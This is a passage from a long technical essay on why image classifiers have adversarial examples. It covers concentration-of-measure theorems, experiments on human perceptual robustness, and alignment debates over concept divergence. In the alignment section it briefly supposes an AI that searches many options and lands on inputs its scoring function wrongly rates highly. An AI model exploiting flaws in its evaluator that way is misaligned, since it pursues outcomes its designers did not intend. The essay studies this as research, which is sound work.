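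They also give a version that doesn't assume the boundary is flat. If a classifier misclassifies a share α < ½ of the noisy copies, then half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − α) of an error. This is concentration of measure applied to the noisy copies of one photograph. All five networks they tested came close to this limit.

The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at the centre of the cloud, where almost none of the copies lie. A classifier could in principle be robust at the centre and still fail on the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues found this in a handwritten-digit network trained on adversarial examples, which had become more robust to small changes but no better at classifying noisy digits.

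Later measurements also differ from what a flat boundary would predict. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* reports experiments on networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 categories. An attack could push about 90% of test pictures into an error. The study then added random noise to each of these pictures 2,000 times. With noise up to five times as large as the successful attack, about 2.6% of the pictures were misclassified at least once. With noise up to ten times as large, about 41% were. If the boundary were flat, noise of that size would cause an error only about once in 66 million tries, so 2,000 tries should almost never have produced one. Either the boundary bends around the picture at that distance, or the attack missed closer errors. The number of errors under noise is therefore only a rough guide to how far away the nearest error is.

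### The effect depends on the number of dimensions

The result is surprising because of the √n in the formula. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives the same dependence in another form. In n dimensions, the share of points that remain outside a set expanded by ε shrinks roughly like exp(−nε²), so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the distance needed for the same effect.

The table below applies the formula Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n to a 1% error rate on a sphere of radius 1. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The figures are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that photographs are spread evenly over a sphere under any measure of distance.

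| Dimensions | Distance from a typical point to an error | Share of the typical separation between two points |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 37% |

The result is startling with 3,072 dimensions, because an attacker needs to cover only 3% of the distance to an unrelated input. With 20 dimensions, the attacker has to cover more than a third of that distance, and few people would be surprised that a picture altered so heavily could fool a classifier. All three rows have the same error rate and are correct applications of the same formula.

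The human version of the theorem depends on how many dimensions of difference people perceive, and a picture's pixel count is a poor guide to that number. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes and attacked networks at each size. The attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. But a sharper copy of the same street scene doesn't give people thousands of new ways to see two scenes as different, so this trend in pixel distance needn't appear under a human metric.

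Directions also count unequally if the inputs vary much more along some than along others. For a stretched bell-shaped cloud, the useful number is the effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the widest direction. A cloud with 3,072 coordinates and an effective dimension of 20 behaves like the last row of the table, because a classifier's errors can all lie at the far end of the widest direction.

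Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. About a hundred directions account for most of the variation among the digits. They treated the most extreme 1% of the data along the direction of greatest variation as a hypothetical error set. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, so no theorem can show that every classifier with a 1% error rate on MNIST has a smaller average distance to its errors. The same error rate corresponds to different distances for the spheres and the digits, as one would expect if H measures something about the data.

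The human version of the theorem is a remarkable result if perceived differences among photographs have thousands of effective dimensions, but true and unremarkable if they have about twenty. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives roughly twenty for natural images of a single class in pixel space.

### Are adversarial examples evidence of concept divergence?

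The theorem also affects how strongly adversarial examples support concept divergence. A likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of finding adversarial examples if divergence is substantial by the probability of finding them if it is slight. A ratio of 1 means that finding them isn't evidence either way.

If a classifier makes at least some errors in a strongly concentrated space, most photographs will almost certainly have a close neighbour that it gets wrong. This holds whether divergence is substantial or slight, because even a small error rate puts an error close to nearly every photograph. In a space without concentration, a classifier with slight divergence could easily have its few errors far from most photographs, so errors next to most of them would suggest a deeper problem.

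The numbers below are invented to show the size of the effect. They start from a 20% probability that divergence is substantial. The last row is for someone who thinks concentration has a 50% chance of being present and is unrelated to how much categories diverge.

| State of the space | Chance of the observation if divergence is substantial | Chance if divergence is slight | Likelihood ratio | New belief in substantial divergence |
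|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concentrated | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 20% |
| Not concentrated | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 67% |
| Unknown, even odds | 0.895 | 0.535 | 1.7 | 29% |

Observing adversarial examples barely changes the belief in divergence if the space is strongly concentrated, but more than triples it otherwise. The person in the last row should also raise their confidence that the space is concentrated from 50% to about 80%. On these numbers, adversarial examples support concentration more than they support divergence.

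This removes one argument that the divergence is large, but it isn't evidence that the divergence is slight. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that a type of image network with random weights also has adversarial examples, though it has learned nothing and so has no concept of an ox that could resemble anyone's. Adversarial examples therefore occur both in a network with no concepts and, on the spheres, in networks that agree with the correct label on all but a tiny share of inputs.

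One way to separate the two hypotheses better is to compare the measured distance to the nearest error with the greatest distance the space would allow. On the spheres the two nearly match, so there is little left for divergence to explain. On MNIST, an ordinary network that Gilmer and colleagues trained had a 0.7% error rate and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3, although an error set of about that size could have been 6.59 away. Concentration under pixel distance can't explain why the errors were so much closer than they had to be.

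The likely reason is that the network relies on directions along which digits hardly vary. Gilmer and colleagues marked off a region in one such direction that contained only 0.01% of the digits, and the average digit was just 0.084 from it. That region has a hundredth of the probability of the one at distance 6.59, yet it is almost eighty times closer. People presumably pay little attention to such directions when they read a digit, so here the evidence favours a real difference between the network and people. Training also matters a great deal. A network trained on adversarial examples had an estimated distance of 5.0, even though its error rate was twice as high, at 1.4%.

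*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines images that a network confidently assigns to a category. Each image starts as random noise, and its pixels are adjusted until the network's confidence passes 90%. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting "cats" look like noise to people, and they vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. The paper argues that the region these images occupy nearly fills the space, so every picture must be close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. For the most robust networks, the generated images in a few categories began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

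This is much better evidence of divergence than adversarial examples are, because a network with human-like categories wouldn't call noise a cat, whatever the value of H. A network that does so could still agree almost perfectly with people on photographs. In geometric arguments, high dimension is usually an alternative explanation to concept divergence, but here it is part of the case for divergence.

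### Why there are errors, and why they look absurd

The theorem assumes an initial 1% error rate without explaining it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that it "reduces the question" of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make any errors.

That still changes what needs explaining, because a 1% error rate is ordinary and has ordinary explanations, such as too little data. The spheres study gives another partial explanation. In one run, Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network with all 500 weights in the correct range and then kept training it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Training is designed to lower average loss, and this can happen when a network becomes slightly more confident on typical points but much worse on very rare ones.

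The absurdity of the errors is harder to explain. Mistaking an ox for a bison might be forgivable, but the network in the ox example labeled the ox a "traffic light". The error-region theorem doesn't distinguish between wrong labels, so it can't predict which one the network will give.

Concentration can at least explain why a small change can produce an absurd label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the geometric argument to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. On the sphere with 3,072 dimensions, a category that covers 10% of the surface is at most about 0.02 from a typical point, and one that covers only 0.1% is at most about 0.06 away. Both distances are tiny next to the typical separation of 1.41 between points. In 20 dimensions the limits are about 0.29 and 0.69, so the rarer label can be much farther away. In their experiments, targeted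 attacks needed only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also find that real image classes don't meet the assumptions behind most of these theorems, and they conclude that geometry alone may be insufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether the sphere theorem explains practical adversarial examples.

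The theorem cannot explain one experiment. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, calling a bird a bicycle, for example, and gave each picture that wrong label. They then trained a new network on only these pictures. The training data looked like nonsense to people, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that help tell birds from bicycles, although people don't notice them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the result would have been different if the network had merely been sensitive to an irrelevant quirk.

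The proof of the error-region theorem doesn't predict this. It works equally well if the errors are pictures with a black corner, and a network trained on black corners would learn nothing about birds. The experiment is also evidence that networks differ from people in a specific way, by using patterns that people ignore. This is compatible with the theorem, because such patterns could explain why a network makes its first few errors, and concentration could explain why most inputs are close to those errors.

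### How alignment writers have used adversarial examples

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They particularly care whether networks learn human concepts, because a system that has learned something other than the concept its designers meant may pursue the wrong thing. People have cited adversarial examples as evidence on both sides of this question.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the usual training methods to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning inputs that look typical but don't get the intended label. He thought more computing power alone wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that getting every small variation of a picture right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right.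 He thought training on adversarial examples would probably work with enough of both.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens as networks and datasets grow. This is a better question than whether adversarial examples exist, because their views predict different answers. The spheres study partly supports both views. The simple network became perfect when trained on 50 million points but not on one million, as Christiano would expect. But a network that started out perfect began making errors after ordinary training, which is closer to Yudkowsky's worry. The post leans towards Christiano's view, suggesting that high-dimensional geometry and patterns that people overlook explain most adversarial examples, and that better methods may remove them.

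In a comment on the post, Wei Dai argues that machine learning systems don't necessarily learn what people want them to learn. He points to specific tendencies of networks, such as relying too much on fine pixel-level detail and giving confident answers when that detail contradicts the overall shape. This is a stronger argument than one from adversarial examples in general, because concentration gives no reason to expect those tendencies. It is also easier to check, because researchers can show a network pictures whose shape suggests one category and whose texture suggests another. According to figures quoted in the discussion, people go by shape 96% of the time, and a very large vision network did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier network. Another commenter took this as a sign that the difference shrinks with scale, while Wei Dai suspected that researchers had reduced it on purpose.

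Others interpret the same failures as signs of a concept that is nearly right. A contributor to *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, a discussion of whether learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts as people, considers a program that plays Go. It handles ordinary positions well but fails on rare ones where stones form large loops. The contributor thinks it fair to say that the program "almost learned a natural abstraction" and merely wasn't robust. If we know only that the failures exist and that the space is concentrated, the likelihood ratio gives no reason to prefer this reading to the pessimistic one.

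For some purposes, the size of the divergence between a model and people hardly matters. *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares adversarial examples with the problem of passing on human intentions to a machine. The machine may match people extremely well on average and still have failures that are almost impossible to find by chance but are everywhere in a high-dimensional space. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an AI system that judges its possible actions with a function that is right on virtually all natural inputs. If the system searched an enormous number of options for the highest-scoring ones, it could easily land on inputs that the function gets wrong. The sphere network would have failed in this way, because it passed 20 million random tests but a search of at most 1,000 small steps found an error.

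## The case that human vision contradicts the theorems' premise

People classify pictures, so a theorem about every classifier must hold for them too. Yet nobody seems to mistake an ox for a traffic light because some pixels are slightly brighter. Pal and colleagues describe people as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robustness on natural images, and ask how that fits with proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. One answer is that the proofs are correct but natural images don't satisfy their premises.

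When people define the correct labels, their error rate is zero, so the error-region theorem can't produce the conflict. The prediction-change theorem does apply to them because it doesn't require any mistakes.

### The sphere theorem, applied to people

The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to any class to which a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. In high dimensions, nearly every input from such a class is either misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, unless the class's peak density V is very large.

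Suppose the classifier is h, the human labelling. It easily meets the condition about half the sphere, since people would call hardly any random array of pixels an ox. People make no errors by their own standard, so the theorem implies that nearly every picture of an ox lies within ε of something they wouldn't call an ox. If human labels are stable, that conclusion is false, so V must be enormous.

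That requirement is weak. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images fill a cube rather than a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the cube. For straight-line distance, the probability that an input is an error or lies within ε of a change of label is at least 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε²), where U is the peak density of the class and equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. In one illustration they use ε = 10, and at that value the bound stays above zero until U reaches about 10²⁷⁴.

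This safety margin is much smaller than it looks, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A class spread evenly over all pictures in which no value uses the top 0.42% of its range, roughly the brightest step out of 255, already has a density of about 10²⁷⁴. Real photographs are far more constrained than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the guarantee covers practically no realistic class. Falling outside the guarantee doesn't make a class robust, though, since the slightly trimmed cube of pictures in this example is almost as concentrated as the full one.

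Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways to escape their guarantees. One is that photographs might lie on a surface with few dimensions, which has no volume, so that U is infinite. They reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the data some volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy pictures. People can label noisy pictures, so the reply is fair, but it doesn't help much, because even in a picture with only 3,072 values, noise of up to 0.05 in either direction still permits densities of up to 10³⁰⁷².

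A classifier could also answer "I don't know" for most possible images, as people do when looking at static. An attacker would then only have to make an ox unrecognisable, which is easier to imagine than turning it into a traffic light. Reducing the detail that reaches the classifier may also help. Human eyes discard a lot of detail, particularly away from the centre of gaze.

Adversarial examples for human vision might exist but be very hard to find, which would weaken the argument from human robustness. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate which pixel changes raise its error. Nobody can do that for a brain, so people may seem robust partly because attackers lack this access.

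High dimension alone isn't the problem either. Shafahi and colleagues show this with a thought experiment called "big MNIST", which replaces every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of b × b identical pixels. An attacker can fool every classifier on at least a given share of the original digits with changes of size ε if and only if an attacker can fool every classifier on at least that share of the big digits with changes of size bε. Distances between digits also grow by a factor of b, so the changes are no larger relative to those distances. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the density rises just enough to cancel the effect. People would expect this result, since enlarging a 7 doesn't change which digit it is.

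In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training produced networks that were easier to fool on bigger digits, but that was a weakness of the training. Networks trained on adversarial examples behaved as predicted, and tolerated changes about twice as large each time the digits doubled in width. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

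Against this background, they conclude that the question of inevitability is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, and the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. If human labels are stable, their stability would be a rare piece of evidence about that distribution.

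### The dilemma

The evidence can be stated without densities. Suppose people label half of all images "animal" (set A) and the other half "not an animal" (set B).

Suppose also that no image in A lies within ε of an image in B. Expanding A by ε then adds nothing to it, so μ(A_ε) = 1/2 and H(1/2, ε) is at most 1/2. In a concentrated space, H(1/2, ε) would be close to 1. So if human labels are stable at distance ε, the space isn't concentrated at that distance.

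Suppose instead that the space is concentrated, with H(1/2, ε) at least 0.99. Expanding A by ε then covers at least 99% of images, as does expanding B, so at least 98% of images lie in both expansions. Each of these images is within ε of one that people call an animal and of one that they don't. Whichever label it has, a change no larger than ε can switch it, so people are vulnerable on at least 98% of images.

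Between these extremes, let v be the share of images that lie within ε of an image with the other human label. These vulnerable images belong partly to A and partly to B, and one of the two sets contains at most v/2 of them. Expanding the opposite set adds only those, so

H(1/2, ε) ≤ (1 + v)/2.

For example, if people are vulnerable on 10% of images, H(1/2, ε) is at most 0.55. When there are more than two categories, we can sort them into two groups that each hold about half of the images.

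The even split matters because stability is easy to achieve when one class dominates. Pal and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust if 95% of the pictures show dogs. We learn almost nothing about the space from that kind of stability.

Under the strict human metric, where ε covers only pictures that people can't tell apart, v should be close to zero. Kamberov assumes that people give such pictures the same label. This assumption fails somewhere along a slow morph from an ox into a teapot, but very few photographs look like the middle of such a morph. So H(1/2, ε) is close to 1/2, and anyone who adopts the strict metric can't assume concentration for sets that hold half of the images.

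### Far apart, but crowded inside

A defender of the error-region theorem can accept all of this, because the dilemma concerns sets that hold half of the probability and follow the boundary between human labels. The theorem concerns a classifier's mistakes, which might make up 1% of the images and can lie anywhere.

Suppose animals and non-animals are far apart, but each class is so concentrated that 99% of it lies within a small distance of any 1% of it. If a classifier gets 1% of each class wrong, then 99% of all images are close to a misclassified one, although no image is close to one with the other human label. The concentric spheres are an example. They are 0.3 apart, so moving a point less than that cannot change its correct label, yet points were on average 0.18 from one that the networks misclassified.

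This defense requires an extra assumption, because when classes are separate, a classifier can put all its errors into one of them. With a hundred equally common classes, for example, a classifier with a 1% error rate could get one class entirely wrong and have no errors near any of the others. The surviving theorem therefore needs an error rate for each class, not just one for the whole space. The assumption is modest, since most image classifiers make some mistakes in every category.

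Pal and colleagues explain when such separation is possible. Suppose a classifier keeps the correct label under every move of up to ε for a share 1 − δ of inputs. They prove that at least one class must then be concentrated in a small volume, with at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. If all K classes are equally common, every class has such a set, containing at least 1 − Kδ of its probability.

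The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the region that the classifier labels "ox". The points that remain are safe, because an attacker can't change the label of a point that lies more than ε inside the region. If the region lies within a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume remains. For n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰. For the classifier to be robust, most ox images must lie in this remaining volume.

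Pal and colleagues infer from people's robustness that photographs probably have small-volume support. Small volume is a weak requirement in 3,072 dimensions, where a ball 10% narrower than another has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume, so almost any restriction on the data would meet it. The argument also uses volume in pixel space, and a human metric doesn't come with a volume, so the theorem doesn't carry over to perceived similarity as H does.

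Small-volume support doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require almost all of each class's probability to lie outside the other classes' sets, even after those sets are expanded by 2ε. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists.

Their example also shows how the two kinds of theorem differ. The inputs of class 1 lie on a sphere, at distances from a point P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply. A flat cut around P separates the classes robustly, because a move of 0.01 can carry only a tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2 across it.

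But class 2 fills nearly the whole sphere, so it is strongly concentrated. In 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier gets 1% of class 2 wrong, about 99% of class 2 lies within 0.08 of an error. A typical point in class 2 is about 1.5 away from class 1. So the correct labels are very stable for class 2, but a slightly inaccurate classifier is fragile almost everywhere in it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a related explanation of how people could be robust while networks aren't. In its toy model, the region for a category is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, in a space of 3,072 pixel values. The squared distance from a random point to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, almost the same as between two random points. For an ellipsoid that uses all the dimensions, it is about 50. If human categories have about 20 dimensions, they should be far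 from everything else. But the figure of 20 describes photographs of cats, not everything people would call a cat. People still see the cat in a noisy photograph, which lies off any surface with 20 dimensions, so the human region must have some thickness in every direction.

### Six questions about an ox

The defender's reply works only if each class is internally concentrated, and under a human metric the dilemma can be repeated within each class. People can see that a picture shows an ox, but also many other things about it, such as whether the ox faces left, is brown or is standing in water.

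Suppose six such yes-or-no questions each split the pictures of oxen evenly and independently, and that pictures with different answers to any of them are more than ε apart. The answers sort the pictures into 64 groups of about 1.6% each, and expanding a group by ε adds no pictures from the others. A classifier could get one group completely wrong and have no error within ε of the other 98.4% of the pictures. If the class were concentrated, the theorem would imply that 99% of the pictures were within ε of an error.

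Any rule that splits a high-dimensional sphere in half has nearly every point close to its boundary. Photographs seem to allow many questions that split them in half but leave most of them far from the boundary, provided ε covers only pictures that people cannot tell apart. A few borderline cases, such as an ox that faces the camera, raise the bound only by the fraction of photographs they make up.

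A looser metric makes the premise easier to defend. If a brown ox counts as similar to a black one, colour no longer separates the groups, and with a large enough ε none of the six questions does. But a larger ε also weakens the conclusion, because an error near almost every picture is less alarming if "near" includes a different animal in a different pose.

### Can a small change alter what people see?

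All of this assumes that human labels are stable. An experiment can find pictures on which people change their answer, but it can't rule out others, so a measured value of v is only a lower bound. People's stability under random noise is also weak evidence, for the same reason that random tests missed the sphere network's errors.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to fool neural networks also fool people. They attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, and showed the altered pictures to 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and people had to choose between two categories such as cat and dog. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of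 255, a limit the researchers set high enough for people to notice the changes.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. Noise makes any picture harder to read, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned the same disturbance upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise but destroyed its fit with the picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data, with an average increase in errors over the control of between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between cat and dog when the picture showed something else, such as an airplane. They chose the attack's target category more often than chance.

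The pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. In a later cat-and-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. But Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation this large may simply hide important parts of the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that an unhurried person gives as the correct one, which makes the hurried viewer f and the unhurried viewer h. The hurried viewer's error set isn't empty, so the error-region theorem can apply to a person after all. A person's concept of "dog" presumably doesn't change when they see an image for only 63 milliseconds, so the experiment is a small but clear case of adversarial examples without concept divergence.

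Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and gave people unlimited time. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw pairs of almost identical pictures and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both pictures might show an omelette, with one altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck". People's choices tended to match the networks' answers, even with changes of only 2 steps.

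The effect on people was tiny, though. In the experiment that compared two wrong categories, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials at 2 steps, where guessing gives 50%. The choices of a network that had not been used to make the pictures matched it on 85.3%. These rates are what we would see if the attack had determined people's choices on 4% of trials and the network's on 71%, with guesses on the rest. When people had to label a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. So the changes affected which picture people found more cat-like but rarely the label they gave.

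### Robust networks as guides to human weak spots

Much larger effects appear when the attacker uses a network that is fairly robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained on adversarial examples to design changes to photographs. They asked people on a crowdsourcing site to sort the altered photographs into nine animal categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and other viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

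They limited the straight-line distance of the change to 30, whereas two photographs of this size are typically about 130 apart. At that limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, nor did blending in another photograph from the target category.

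If these results hold for photographs in general, human labels are not stable under pixel distance at ε = 30. In that case v is around 0.9 and the bound on H(1/2, ε) rises to 0.95, which is too high to be evidence against concentration. The results aren't evidence for concentration either, because the human boundary could run close to most pictures while some other set expands very little. A distance of 30 is also fairly large, since spreading it evenly over the picture changes each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. The chosen category first received more than 10% of the answers at a distance of 9, or about 6 steps.

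Designed changes at a distance of 30 overturn most of the labels people give, but Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes up to that distance leave the labels intact. The sphere network showed the same contrast between designed changes and random noise.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier that makes mistakes in noise must have adversarial examples nearby. They add that people sometimes make mistakes too, so human adversarial examples may be inevitable. Given the figures above, that conclusion is too strong. Suppose people always mislabelled a particular 1% of a photograph's noisy copies at that noise level. By Ford and colleagues' theorem, half of the copies would lie within 0.18 of a mislabelled one. A change of 0.18 spread evenly across the pixels is about an eighth of one brightness step, which is too small for a normal image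 file to store, so people would have to give different labels to pictures that no one could tell apart.

Many human mistakes are momentary lapses that don't depend on the picture, and the argument doesn't account for them. Gaziv and colleagues included plain circles and triangles to estimate how often participants answered carelessly, and corrected for those lapses. A participant who presses the wrong button on 1% of trials has a 1% error rate but no fixed set of misclassified pictures to expand.

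While studying why progress on robust networks had stalled, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some attacks changed the labels people gave to pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Their best network correctly labelled 73.71% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. They showed the 2,629 attacked pictures it got wrong to three members of their own team and to the AI model GPT-4. They classed 727 of these as "invalid" because too few raters, with too little confidence, recovered the original label. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network.

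Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set, close to the ceiling they predict for networks with unlimited computing power. The estimate assumes that people would get every one of the 7,371 pictures that the raters did not label right, and it implies an accuracy of about 64% on the rest. Results from three raters, all from the research team, are weak evidence for a human limit. The attack was also aimed at the network, so one aimed at people might cause them to make more errors.

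The invalid pictures also affect the network's score. If people define the correct label, and they see a deer in an altered picture of a horse, then a network that answers "deer" is right. A benchmark that keeps the old label counts that answer as an error. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Robust networks are still imperfect guides to human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each choice matched exactly one network in the pair, so the average match rate had to be about 50% whatever people chose. The four networks tested scored between 48.6% and 51.3%, which shows only that none of them was closer to people than the others.

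Seventeen other robust networks are a fairer test because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from an image generator and weren't small changes to photographs, so these results don't measure v. But an attacker who uses such networks to find weak spots in human vision will probably miss some.

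### Changes people can see and changes they can't

Gaziv and colleagues' pictures show that people aren't robust to every change that is small in pixels. They don't show this for changes that are small under a strict human metric, which doesn't count two pictures as close if people see one as a dog and the other as a bird. The same is true of the pictures in which Bartoldson and colleagues' raters saw the wrong animal. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made their changes noticeable.

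Some of the evidence for human robustness is also limited because it comes from visible changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which geometric patterns cover pictures at increasing opacity. People's accuracy fell gradually, while the networks' fell more steeply. At the highest opacity, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people recognised. The patterns are easy to see, so the test measures how well people recognise pictures through visual clutter.

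Researchers have also tested whether people can guess the label that a network will give to an adversarial picture. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement drops to near chance with better controls. The dispute matters for comparing people with networks, but a person can guess that a machine will answer "traffic light" while still seeing an ox.

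Under the strict metric, then, humans are robust almost by definition, and the failure of concentration at one half follows without any experiment on photographs. This argument is valid, but a critic who calls the error-region theorem circular should be uneasy about it too, because it also depends on people supplying both the distance and the labels.

The remaining doubt concerns changes that people can't report but that still influence their answers. To study these, researchers first have to establish what people can detect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks as models of brain activity, estimated the detection threshold in a pilot test where people tried to tell pictures apart, and then used mostly changes below it. Veerabadran and colleagues' changes of 2 steps may also be too small for people to report, although in a control experiment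 with their pictures, people perceived more distortion in the targeted pictures than in the controls.

Suppose such a test confirmed that people can't tell two pictures apart, yet they answered "cat" on 52% of trials for one and 50% for the other. Kamberov's assumption would then be slightly false, because h would be a set of probabilities rather than a single label. The most common answer would rarely change, except for pictures that people already find ambiguous. The vulnerable share v would grow by about the share of ambiguous pictures, which should be small for ordinary photographs of oxen and teapots.

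## Can perceived similarity be measured without relying on human categories?

A human similarity metric is built from people's answers to questions, and human categories affect the answers to some questions more than others. Researchers can ask whether two pictures are the same, which of two pictures looks more like a third, or whether two pictures show the same kind of thing. The more the answers depend on h, the stronger the objection that the metric is circular.

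### Are these two pictures the same?

In a discrimination test, people judge whether two images are the same, without any mention of categories. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) reports one that used 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs. A person saw a patch for one second and then, after a quarter-second gap, a distorted copy of it, perhaps blurred or slightly shifted, and said whether the two were the same. Three people judged each pair, and the pair's score is the share who answered "same". People gave that answer on 27.9% of trials with a distorted copy.

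People are unreliable even at this. Each participant also saw 40 check pairs, 32 identical and 8 with heavy noise, and on average answered "same" for 70.4% of the 40. Even if none of those answers went to the noisy pairs, people called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. If people make such errors independently at a 12% rate, a rule that counts two pictures as distinguishable after one "different" among three answers would count about a third of identical pairs as distinguishable. Anyone who builds a metric this way has to choose a cutoff, and the cutoff affects which pictures count as close.

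People's answers also depend on how the pictures are shown. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) showed people whole pictures for half a second each, with an unrelated picture between the two they had to compare. People judged 20.4% of the altered pictures identical to the original. They would presumably have noticed many of those changes if they had seen the two pictures side by side with no time limit. Neither result is more correct, because whether two pictures are indiscriminable always depends on the person and the situation.

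*SoK* (2024) models a human-like observer who looks at a single input and decides whether it is adversarial. This yes-or-no test measures how suspicious a picture looks, but it doesn't measure the distance between two pictures. If a picture of an ox were replaced with a good photograph of a different ox, the new picture would pass.

### Which of these is closer?

Most human data on similarity come from comparison tests. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 such judgements, at roughly three seconds each. These judgements can rank distances but don't give them a unit, so choosing ε still requires finding out where people stop noticing differences.

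Graded judgements are also easier to influence, because people can choose what to compare. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Psychologists call a judgement "cognitively penetrable" if what a person thinks or decides can change it. A discrimination test is less open to this influence because it has a right answer, and *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) describes the same-or-different data as the more objective of the two sets. Zhang and colleagues also used small patches, partly to reduce the influence of meaning. The two tests largely agree on those patches. Across many metrics, those that predicted people's preferences well also predicted which pairs people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.928.

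Fu and colleagues worked with whole pictures and controlled for categories differently. They used an image generator to make three pictures from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. People then chose which of two pictures was more like the third. Of 100,000 such triplets, the researchers kept the 20,019 that at least six people had judged, all giving the same answer. Since all three pictures come from one category, people can't use category to choose between them. This also means that the judgements don't measure similarity between categories, such as between an ox and a teapot.

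### Do these mean the same thing?

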